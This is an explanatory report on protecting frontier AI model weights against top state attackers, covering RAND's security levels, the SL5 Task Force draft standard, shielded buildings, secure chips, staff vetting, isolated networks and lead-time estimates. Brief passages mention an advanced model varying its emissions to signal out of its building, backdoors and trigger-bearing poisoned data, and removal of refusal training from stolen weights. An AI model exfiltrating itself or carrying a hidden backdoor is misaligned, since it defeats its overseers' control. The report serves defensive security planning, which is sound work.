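# Lead times for security against top state attackers, and the case for committing to it years ahead

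## What protection against top state attackers means, and the claim about early commitments

An AI developer stores each trained model as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without the developer's permission, so developers guard it, and guarding it gets more expensive as the likely thief gets more capable. Good corporate security can stop most criminals. But if a major power's government has made the theft a top priority, stopping its intelligence service would take shielded buildings, specially designed chips and vetted staff, which nobody can add in a few weeks. Some people conclude that developers should promise this work in writing years before any model needs it. That conclusion depends on several separate claims, some better supported than others.

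### Model weights, and why a theft is permanent

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it can do, to improve its outputs. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which gave the field its vocabulary, singled out weights because one file holds the results of so much spending on computing power, data and research. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of this spending. To use them, the thief needs the model's architecture (its internal layout), which may be possible to work out from the weights themselves, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

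Monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to a stolen copy of the model. The developer can also train the model to refuse certain requests, but a thief can train that behaviour out again, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in the talk *Security*. Lahav and Nevo, who both worked on the RAND study, called the removal of many such safeguards "fairly straightforward" in *The AI Security Landscape*. The developer also cannot take back the stolen file, which the thief can copy as often as he likes. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. The cases involved models from Meta and Mistral.

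The size of model weights helps the defender. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, and most employees need to use the model but not to read the file, so a developer can keep the weights in a few places behind interfaces that resist copying. Research ideas are harder to protect, since an engineer can remember them after leaving the building. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied this second problem in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study, using the same scales of attackers and defences.

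### Five kinds of attack and five levels of security

RAND sorted attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind them, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. The table gives RAND's upper bounds for each category and one of the many measures it listed for each level.

| Attack | People, time and budget | Level | One measure at that level |
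|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor authentication for staff accounts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | Weights stay on servers and never on laptops |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
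| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 | Hardware caps how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5 | Weights outside production use sit on a completely isolated network |

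The SL4 measure takes advantage of the file's size. If hardware limits the outflow to 100 kilobytes a second, one terabyte takes almost four months to leave, and the security team has that long to notice. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and little inconvenience, while others thought it ineffective and bound to get in the way of legitimate work.

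OC categories classify operations, and one government can run operations in several categories. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that the most capable states care about most. An OC5 operation, or top-tier state attack, becomes a realistic threat to a model once some government ranks that model among its few highest priorities, so whether a developer needs SL5 depends on how important its models become.

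States also have methods that nobody else has. Of the 38 ways of stealing weights that RAND catalogued, experts judged eight to be probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but within reach for OC4 or OC5. Lahav and Nevo gave the historical example of eavesdroppers using the radiation from electronic equipment to reconstruct what it is processing. A researcher named Van Eck published this technique in 1985, but governments had been using it since the Second World War, so for four decades everyone else was exposed to an attack they had never heard of. Defences against top state attackers therefore have to allow for methods the defender does not know about. RAND's answer was redundancy, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

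Even so, SL5 does not guarantee protection. RAND defined the four lower levels as systems that "can likely thwart" the matching attacks, but SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. RAND drew the measures from a literature review and interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The SL5 list is therefore an informed starting point that specialists still dispute.

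The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, is doing the most to turn that list into engineering requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security leaders. The task force's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. These figures match RAND's for OC5 almost word for word, so the standard does not independently confirm them.

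The Task Force added an explanation of why a state would put so much effort into an attack. In its main scenario, a developer is close to fully automating AI research, after which its models could help build their own successors. Rival governments would want to steal such a model or stop its owner from using it. The draft standard therefore covers sabotage as well as theft, and it protects research software, training data and model outputs along with the weights.

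### Whether anyone could reach SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to put every measure in place. RAND had left out any measure that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. SL5 was still not possible because several of the remaining measures did not yet exist as products, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf tools could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Commercial AI models are such systems because customers reach them online.

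Staff vetting is the clearest example of why companies need government help. A company cannot investigate a job applicant the way a government investigates someone for a security clearance. Thiergart and colleagues designed five tiers of private vetting as the closest feasible substitute, and they list as an open question whether any private scheme can be enough.

RAND has since narrowed its 2024 verdict. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, sets out a design for SL5 facilities that run already trained models, and argues that developers or governments could build them now with proven technology. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and the report recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The report also calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so the design is still only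 a plan. The obstacles of 2024 largely remain for a company that wants to train new models and serve millions of customers.

In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and working towards a solid SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and others well behind. Her estimate was informal, and she noted that no company publishes this information.

### How a safety framework triggers a protection

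A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which protections it will have in place as its models reach given capabilities. Early examples are Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and OpenAI's preparedness framework, both from 2023. RAND described them as documents that match a model's capabilities and risks to safety requirements the company commits to meet.

The developer first describes a capability that would make a model dangerous in the wrong hands, called the capability threshold. It then names the protection that a model past the threshold must have. Finally, it tests its models, and any that cross the threshold may go ahead only with that protection. For example, Nevo, who led the RAND study, reports in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind's framework at the time called for SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass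 casualty event. Nevo objected that SL2 would not stop a crime syndicate or a disloyal employee.

A threshold works well as a trigger when the protection is quick to add. If tests in March show a dangerous capability and the remedy is stricter access control, the developer can have it running by summer. But if the remedy is a new building and a new generation of chips, three years away, the developer has to either hold the model back for three years or proceed without the protection, and competition will push it to proceed. This can happen even to a developer that sincerely follows its framework, because a threshold doesn't require anyone to begin work before a model reaches it.

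### The argument for committing early

The case for written promises tries to fix that gap. It needs two terms. Lead time is the time from the decision to build a protection to the day it works. Warning time is the time between the first clear sign that a developer will need a protection and the day it needs it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The need may come soon. Within a few years some developer may hold a model that a leading state would treat as a top-priority target.
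2. For SL5, the lead time is longer than the warning time, so a developer that waits for a clear sign will be late.
3. Companies do not have enough reason of their own to start the work unprompted.
4. Only an advance commitment, meaning a written promise made well before the protection is needed, will make them start.

Nobody in the literature described so far defends all four premises. For the premise about timing, Thiergart and colleagues rely on developers' own forecasts. OpenAI expected to have automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI might be one to two years from building its next generation by itself. These companies raise money on such expectations, so their forecasts are not neutral. But the premise is only that such forecasts have a serious chance of being right, and a planner facing an irreversible loss has reason to prepare for outcomes that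 are less likely than not.

The claim about lead times comes from the people who design the protections. RAND warned that some of the SL5 work, such as rethinking how data centres are built, might take years. The Task Force limited its first draft to long-lead items, which are protections that nobody can add at short notice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that isolated facilities need specialised construction, accreditation and possibly coordination with government. These authors are well placed to judge how long such facilities take to build. But the case for committing early also depends on warning time, which depends on how fast AI capabilities grow and how early tests reveal them. Judging that requires different expertise.

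Nevo's doubt about companies' motives rests on standard economics. He grants that developers have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property, but most of the harm from a compromised model would fall on others. If a foreign power hides a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, for example, the developer's peacetime profits do not change. A company that spends heavily on security when its rivals do not also loses ground to them. In support, Nevo pointed to developers' weak published commitments, though these are better evidence of what developers had promised than of what they were doing in private.

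These writers do not ask for binding promises. In 2024 RAND advised developers to finish one security level before investing in the next. It made an exception for developers that must climb several levels within a few years, which should identify the slow measures and start them in parallel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may one day need the top levels to plan long-lead items now, because an early start "preserves optionality", and they call their framework descriptive rather than prescriptive. The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, with six months needed to switch to it once the long-lead items are in place. Nevo proposes a national programme led by the White House, with tens of billions of dollars for government-owned facilities, and leaves open whether companies would later adopt the results voluntarily, for a reward or under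 a legal requirement. Thiergart suggested inducements such as cheaper power for developers that reach a given level.

All of this supports starting early and keeping the option open, which is different from making a promise. A developer can buy an option without promising anything, by paying a chip designer today for a security feature it may want in three years. It can also publish a pledge to reach SL5 by 2029 but order nothing, which leaves it without the option. Anyone arguing that developers should promise now has to show that companies will not buy the option unless a written commitment binds them, and that a government programme, a subsidy or a legal requirement would not get them to do it either. They must also assume that the protection is worth the money and lost productivity, a judgment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expressly decline to make.

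## Which protections take years, and how long each takes

Whether a developer can wait for a clear sign before starting depends on how long the work takes. The fullest list of that work is the SL5 Task Force's draft standard (version 0.1, March 2026). Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a supplement to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The draft's long-lead items are mainly facilities, hardware and skills that an organisation has to build up. A web copy marked as updated on June 4, 2026 lists 43 controls and still presents the text as a first revision.

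The draft standard gives no duration for any individual item and is never more precise than "years." A planner can learn from it what to build and roughly in what order, but has to get the durations from builders, chip suppliers and accrediting officials.

### Buildings

US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material in rooms that meet the ICD 705 directive. Thiergart and colleagues build on that directive to define a protected area they call a Red Zone. Any machine with network access to a protected model or secret must be inside one, whether it is on a researcher's desk in a San Francisco office or in a server hall elsewhere. A developer therefore needs Red Zones wherever it wants people to work on its best models.

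The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier that muffles sound. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and any windows must stay shut and block light and radio signals. Air ducts, power lines and sprinkler pipes have to cross the barrier without weakening it, which is difficult in a data centre because the machines need so much power and cooling. Every entrance has two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague.

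Further work goes into TEMPEST, the US government's countermeasures against radio leakage. These involve putting radio shielding in the building's shell, conditioning the power supply so that nobody can read the machines' activity off the power line, and keeping wireless equipment out. Racks that process protected weights get a second shield, which has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, across frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. One reason for the second shield is that an advanced model might vary its own emissions to send messages out of the building.

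The developer first has to decide whether to protect only against the theft of weights and encryption keys or also against sabotage and the theft of research ideas. That choice determines which ICD 705 requirements apply. It also affects the site and the layout, because fences and controlled areas around the Red Zone are supposed to expose an intruder before he reaches it. Guards have to be close by, because ICD 705 allows them five minutes to respond to an alarm where secret material is left in the open, and fifteen where staff have locked it in approved containers. The five-minute limit probably applies to servers with live weights, since staff can hardly lock them in a safe overnight. The developer then completes the detailed design, constructs the building, and installs sensors and armoured cable runs. Finally, an official accredits the finished room by confirming that it meets the rules.

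The government accredits government rooms. Thiergart and colleagues would let the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the developer's rooms, which removes one outside body from the schedule. They leave open whether a company's certificate for its own building means much. A developer that later needs government approval, for instance to take on classified work, might have to go through accreditation again.

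Nobody has settled whether an existing data centre could become a Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to design the shielding in from the start as far as practicable. In his sprint proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-tier state attack. But he also asked the US government to study which commercial and government sites it could convert. The answer matters because companies are already building so many data centres. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). If conversion turns out to be impractical, developers will not be able to use any hall built without the shielding for SL5 later.

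Shrinking the protected area is probably the best way to shorten construction. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether a weight enclave, the innermost part of the network, needs its own rack, room or building, or whether the racks need the full 100 decibels. A developer that can isolate its weights at the rack level has much less to build than one that needs a separate building. Nevo's approach was to start with small pilot facilities that run trained models but do not train large new ones, and to move to full-scale construction once the pilots had exposed the design problems.

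Builders have had few specialised documents to work from. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres and recommended developing one in phases. NIST, the US standards agency, has since published a first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which covers threats, gaps and basic recommendations. For SL5, builders still have only version 0.1 of the Task Force's standard.

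### Chips

Training and running a large model takes thousands of AI accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic involved. Each sits in a server with an ordinary processor, called the host, which sends it work. An attacker who controls the host can normally access the accelerator's memory, which holds the model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect a model even if an attacker controls the host, taps the cables between chips or gets hold of the chip itself.

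In their design, data reaches the accelerator encrypted. The chip shuts the host out of the relevant memory, decrypts the data, does the computation, encrypts the result and only then lets the host back in. This needs several features in the silicon:

- The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that serves as its identity and that the host cannot read.
- The chip uses that key to sign a record of the firmware it started up with, so that another machine can check the record before sending it anything sensitive. This is called attestation.
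- The chip itself controls which memory the host can reach, and the host cannot override it even with full privileges.
- Links between chips carry only encrypted data.
- Tamper protection covers the computing cores as well as the key store, because the data in the cores is unencrypted while they work.
- The chip refuses to run any code that lacks an approved signature.

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation has some of these protections. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control its own memory isolation and code checks, but they find that in Blackwell both depend on a protected area in the host's processor. Commercial suppliers also leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against, so they don't promise protection from someone with a probe and access to the machine. The documents cited for these findings are NVIDIA's own, the latest from August 2025, and a later chip may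 do better.

A third gap applies to current designs generally. An attacker who controls the host may be able to leak data by running many small, permitted operations in a sequence nobody intended. Checking each operation's signature does not prevent this, because each operation is legitimate. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack.

Chips have the most rigid timetable of the long-lead items. A chip company settles the architecture, completes the detailed design and sends it to the factory, a step called tapeout, after which nobody can add a circuit. The developer therefore has to write its security requirements into the purchase contract and press for them while the supplier is still choosing the architecture. Thiergart and colleagues write that the features take years to develop and that "influence over roadmaps cannot be gained retroactively". Once chips arrive, the developer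 tests a sample to check that the host is locked out and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time.

A developer that misses the design stage has to wait for another generation and buy its hardware again. In the meantime, it can work around part of the problem, for example by merging several operations into single blocks of code, known as fused kernels, and verifying that these blocks leak nothing alone or in combination. This needs no help from the chip supplier but complicates the developer's software. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, takes a hardware approach in which users don't have to trust the host processor and the firmware checks the order of operations. Neither approach would protect a Blackwell chip against someone who opens it up.

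The US government could shorten the wait because it already has some of the technology. Nevo noted in the IFP proposal that US agencies have declined to share some sensitive anti-tamper methods with industry. He suggested that the government license or release the relevant methods and pay for test sites where specialists attack AI hardware. He also wanted publicly funded research to bring new protections to at least level 5 on the government's nine-level scale of technological maturity. Companies would still have to turn them into products.

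### People

An SL5 developer needs security specialists to build and run the system, and vetted people it can trust near the weights. Both are hard to find quickly. There is some evidence on how long the specialists take to hire. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish (2024) recalled that Anthropic's security team in 2022 was himself and one colleague, both part-time. Two years later it had a few dozen people and planned to double soon, though Ladish had left by then and was describing it from outside. The growth also came from ordinary commercial hiring, without the vetting that SL5 would add.

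For that vetting, Thiergart and colleagues have the developer assign each position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the job comes to protected models and critical systems. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The developer checks the answers against sources it may lawfully use, and at the top two levels also interviews the applicant and the references. It repeats the screening every 18 months for SenL-1 and every 13 months for SenL-5.

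Staff take on more obligations at each level. At SenL-3 they have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and at SenL-4 they have to give notice of travel. At SenL-5 some restrictions continue after the employee leaves. Recruiters for these posts have to ask researchers with plenty of other offers to accept conditions that most employers do not impose.

Two-person rules increase the number of staff needed. Sensitive operations on the weights require two approvals, at least one from a SenL-5 employee. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. If a zone is in use around the clock, keeping two people there for all 168 hours of the week takes at least nine employees working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

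The draft is also unclear about how many people need SenL-5 vetting, and the answer could make the programme much larger. Thiergart and colleagues describe SenL-5 as the level for the custodians of the weights, which suggests a small group. But every access point to the SL5 network is inside a Red Zone, where everyone below SenL-5 needs a constant escort. If this rule is taken literally, a developer with several hundred researchers on that network would have to vet nearly all of them to SenL-5 or supply them with escorts. A later version may relax the rule, but until then a planner cannot estimate the size of the vetting programme, which largely determines how long it takes.

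Private vetting also has a limit that more time cannot remove, because a company cannot simply apply for government clearances for its staff. An applicant needs a federal agency as sponsor and official duties that require access to classified information, according to a RAND study of US government vetting. Thiergart and colleagues name classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new law as three ways to get government help. In an IFP proposal, Nevo likewise says that better screening may need changes in the law, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for exemptions from employment rules. State privacy law could also be an obstacle. The Task Force has not worked out how much monitoring California and Illinois permit, and it has no settled method for screening foreign nationals.

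Screening files also become a target. Ladish described how Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including applicants' answers about debts, relationships and foreign contacts. A developer that collects the same answers has to have protection in place before it sends out the first form.

Parts of this can start immediately. A company can decide which positions belong at which level without a building or a supplier, and it can begin collecting disclosures while the Red Zone is still being designed. Thiergart and colleagues also allow new staff to work with provisional access during vetting if other controls compensate for the unfinished checks. This keeps a slow investigation from leaving a post empty, but it means that people who have not been fully vetted work on the systems that the vetting is meant to protect.

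### The isolated network and the way researchers work

The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the outside world. Thiergart and colleagues place one or more weight enclaves inside it, which are smaller, stricter zones for the machines that work directly with the weights. Protected models are trained and run in these enclaves, as is interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. All other work stays in the wider network, where researchers have more freedom.

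Inside an enclave, nothing runs until the developer has tested and signed it, and nobody may write code interactively. A researcher who now changes a line, runs the program and changes it again would have to send each version through testing first. In the wider network, the paper allows quick experiments, including ones that AI models design and run, as long as they run in confined environments with few privileges. It does not estimate the overall loss of speed.

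The enclave's last defence is a hardware cap on the rate of outgoing data, of the kind RAND listed for SL4. The enclave design leaves the rate to each developer. RAND's rate of 100 kilobytes a second would still let out about 100,000 characters of plain text every second, so a research team could get answers out without much trouble.

Training across several sites runs into the same limit. Machines that train one model together keep exchanging gradients, which are corrections to the model's weights. An uncompressed gradient contains one number for each weight, so it is about as large as the model. A single exchange would take months under RAND's cap, and training needs a great many. Thiergart and colleagues confine each enclave to one building and forbid direct network links between enclaves. Anything larger than the cap allows has to travel on encrypted drives. They suggest that some kinds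 of training might work with one exchange a day by courier, but they call this speculative and accept that distributed training may prove infeasible. If it does, a developer that plans to spread its next training run over several campuses would have to choose between SL5 and its building plan.

Developers can use less bandwidth by moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, stripping out a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves, or sending out a short experiment plan for a weaker model to carry out. All three methods depend on the protected model being far larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. If this stops being true, according to the paper, developers will need some other control.

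Much of the equipment is easy to add once the rooms exist. Links between sites need two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that one company's mistake does not expose the data. Both must meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption hardware. Securing the software takes longer. An enclave should contain only the code it needs, but Nevo noted in the IFP proposal that leading AI companies can have codebases of up to billions of lines. Someone has to work out which parts belong in the enclave, rewrite what is unsafe and review the rest. Nevo proposed that DARPA, the US defence research agency, develop tools to harden and verify such code.

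Before a developer depends on these rules, practice would show which research habits fail under them. MATS, a research training programme where Thiergart is a mentor, reports that her team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI developers.

No one can estimate how long it will take to develop reliable screening for outside training data and code, which may carry hidden attacks, such as text that makes a model misbehave when it meets a trigger. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside material to wait in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it and people have reviewed what the software flags. A developer can build the staging area now. But Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an open research problem and say that today's best methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. More money and an earlier start may help,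 but planners still couldn't set a completion date.

### Suppliers

A state that cannot get into the building can attack the companies that supply it. Ladish gave the F-35 fighter as an example. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property, and Chinese attackers obtained much of it by breaking into less secure contractors and working their way to others. Chip companies are also exposed. In 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$, acting without state involvement, tricked people into giving it access and stole Nvidia source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees.

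Thiergart and colleagues take most of their supplier rules from US guidance, NIST SP 800-161. The developer lists its suppliers and ranks them by how much damage a compromised part could do. It writes security terms into its contracts and requires suppliers to pass them on to subcontractors, with checks that reach companies four or five steps away. It examines incoming parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Supplier staff who work on critical components get a sensitivity level, as the developer's own staff do.

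A developer can draw up the list or X-ray a part at any time. Contract terms are harder to add after the developer has bought the hardware, because the supplier then has little reason to accept them. Tampering with chips is an even greater risk, because an attacker who alters the design or manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection on the chip. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want safeguards throughout design and production, but they recommend having several suppliers only where feasible.

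Access to government resources would again save time. The US Trusted Foundry programme vets chip manufacturers, but it is open only to companies doing government work. Nevo's IFP proposal includes a government map of AI supply chains, lists of trusted suppliers and possibly a reserve of critical components, modelled on the national oil reserve. A developer that suddenly needed parts could then draw on components that had already been checked.

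### Ideas need more of the slow protections

Keeping research methods secret as well as weights requires more protections. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are concerned with algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems markedly better. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, three years of progress would cut the computing power needed more than twentyfold. A thief who learned the methods would get that saving on every model he trained afterwards.

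A bandwidth cap does little to protect insights, because a valuable idea may fit into one sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal insights, in nine categories, and many involve no hacking. The experts they consulted rated two routes, spying through human contacts and mistakes by the developer's own staff, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An employee can accidentally give away a method at a conference or over dinner.

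The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels. Developers also need suitable protection for the weights, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. They think most organisations could reach the first two levels quickly and that leading developers could probably begin on the third today. The top two require isolated and shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, divided supply chains, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help, and full implementation could be years away.

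A developer can protect its weights and its insights to different degrees. The authors give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. This choice also affects lead time. Protecting insights requires rules about travel and conversation that apply to the whole research staff, while weights can be kept in an enclave, where the strictest rules apply only to a few machines and the people who run them. The authors therefore expect protecting insights to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does.

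### Measured times and estimates

The table separates observed times from estimates. A dash means that neither the draft standard nor Nevo's proposal contains a figure for the item.

| Item | Observed time | Estimate | Adding it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | One year, from the founding of the Task Force to its first draft (Thiergart and colleagues) | – | Possible, but the other items depend on them |
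| Red Zone buildings | – | Planning "years in advance" (Thiergart and colleagues) | Unproven; Nevo wants a study of conversions |
| Chip security features | – | "Years to develop" (Thiergart and colleagues) | Only by replacing the chips |
| Security specialists | About two years from two part-timers to a few dozen people at Anthropic (Ladish) | – | Possible |
| Vetted staff | – | – | Possible, though the top tier may need government help |
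| Air-gapped network and enclaves | – | – | Devices yes, once the rooms exist; software more slowly |
| Reliable screening of outside data | – | None possible until research succeeds | Unknown |
| Supplier controls | – | – | Inspections yes, contract terms with difficulty |

Both observed times are for preparation. They don't show how long a shielded hall takes from first drawing to accreditation, or how long a chip takes to deliver after a new requirement is set. The claim that these items take years is therefore based on specialists' judgment. The reason is clear for chips, since nobody can change a finished design. For buildings, the claim depends on whether existing ones can be converted, which is still unknown. For staff, it depends on how many people the final standard puts in the top tier.

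Completed projects would be better evidence. A planner can ask a contractor for the dates of its last few ICD 705 rooms, and ask a chip company when it will finalize the architecture of its next generation. Records of US clearances and government cloud approvals would also help, because the full SL5 standard will build on the controls behind two of those approvals, FedRAMP High and the Pentagon's Impact Level 6. A developer that already meets those controls has less to do. The Institute for Security and Technology lists a concrete roadmap to SL5 among the Task Force's main deliverables, and the duration of each item would belong in that roadmap.

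### Where the five-year figure comes from

One longer estimate, five years, circulates for the effort as a whole. In his February 2024 talk, Ladish attributed to RAND the narrower view that some of the necessary research and development might take "as long as five years". He said he did not know enough to judge this and invited the audience to prove it wrong. In his recap a few minutes later, he extended the estimate to the whole effort, saying "It could take five years to get to Security Level 5." An automatic summary posted under the transcript repeats the broader version.

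Ladish was referring to a ten-page interim report RAND published in 2023. The full study came out after the talk. In its conclusions and its chapters on the security levels, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues say only that some efforts may take years. Any citation of five years as RAND's estimate should use the interim report's wording, because the talk alone gives only a second-hand upper limit for part of the research. Construction and hiring could add to that time or overlap with it.

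Later estimates are shorter, but they cover different things. In May 2025 Thiergart said the Task Force's target was to make SL5 possible for US developers within three years, "ideally shorter". In March 2026 the Task Force was aiming for 2028 or 2029. Nevo's 2025 IFP proposal describes a government effort lasting two to three years, though full-scale construction would begin only after successful pilots.

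Five years from the interim report, three years from Thiergart's talk, and the longer version of Nevo's sprint all end in 2028. But the people behind these figures share much of their thinking, so their agreement should count for little more than a single informed guess. Nevo led the RAND work, Ladish said conversations with its authors had influenced him, and the Task Force took its definition of SL5 from RAND.

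RAND's August 2026 design for data centres that only run trained models seems to contradict all of them, since it needs only proven technology. It avoids several of the slow problems by doing less. The software is fixed, so nobody needs to test and sign new research code every day. Data diodes let information cross a boundary in only one direction, and engineers use mathematical proofs to check the most sensitive components and the rules for passing data between zones. But the design is still a plan, and its lead time begins when someone decides to build it.

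A small facility like this could be useful well before a full SL5 campus is ready. In the IFP proposal, Nevo suggested that pilot sites could serve as emergency shelter for a model that turns out to be critical only after it has been trained. The developer could move the weights there and keep running the model, but would still have no SL5 site to train the next one.

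## Working out when the work must start

A developer can find the latest day to begin building a protection by counting back from the day it will need it:

latest start = date of need − lead time

If the developer instead waits for a clear sign, such as a model crossing a capability threshold, it will go without the protection for a while:

unprotected period = lead time − warning time

A zero or negative result means waiting does no harm. For SL5, both quantities are estimates, and plausible changes in either can move the latest start date from next year to the year before last.

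### When a developer might need SL5

Intelligence services will not announce when they make a developer's model a top priority. The automation of AI research, the Task Force's main scenario, is a workable substitute for that date because companies and forecasters have given dates for it.

The earliest of these dates comes from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's public list of dated goals. Anthropic considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development and AI. This date is the early end of what Anthropic considers plausible, not a central estimate.

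Harvey (2025) reported in late October, in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, that OpenAI wanted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and an automated researcher by 2028. The Decoder gave the second date as March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI said it had met the first goal and was keeping the second. The intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while the automated researcher, as Fortune (2026) describes it, could set its own research questions.

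The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when a narrower milestone will arrive. This is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August 2026 the group reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. All the August forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so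 a deliberate slowdown would make the dates later.

Under the group's simplest method, a disagreement about how much AI helps programmers now can shift the forecast date for an Automated Coder by about two years. The method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate of today's uplift is 2. He assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, ending in May 2028. But he treats 1.04, the low end of a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, as roughly the lowest believable figure for today. Growth from that level takes almost nine doublings and ends in spring 2030.

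Some protections must be in place before the model that makes them necessary exists. A top-tier state attack can take several years, so a state that expects automated research in 2028 has reason to recruit an employee or compromise a supplier well before then. Even if a shielded building opens on time, it does little to stop a recruit the developer has already hired to work there.

### A worked example

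Nobody has measured a lead time for SL5 as a whole. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues wrote that preserving the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now." The 33 months from then to the end of 2028 serve here only as an illustration. Counting to the end of 2029 would give 45 months. The table also uses the longer estimate of five years.

| Date of need | Basis for the date | Latest start (33 months) | Latest start (five years) |
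|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Anthropic's "early 2027" | May 2024 | February 2022 |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated researcher | June 2025 | March 2023 |
| June 2030 | Lifland's median for an Automated Coder, April 2026 | September 2027 | June 2025 |

Work that starts in December 2026 and takes 33 months is ready in September 2029. That is 31 months late if the security is needed in February 2027, 18 months late if it is needed in March 2028, and nine months early if it is needed in June 2030. If the work takes five years, it is ready in December 2031, 18 months after the last of those dates.

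No developer could realistically have met the earliest start date, May 2024, because the Task Force didn't publish even a draft standard until almost two years later. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosted the Task Force, reached the broadly similar conclusion that, on the default path, it expects SL5 will probably arrive after AI research has passed the thresholds for automation.

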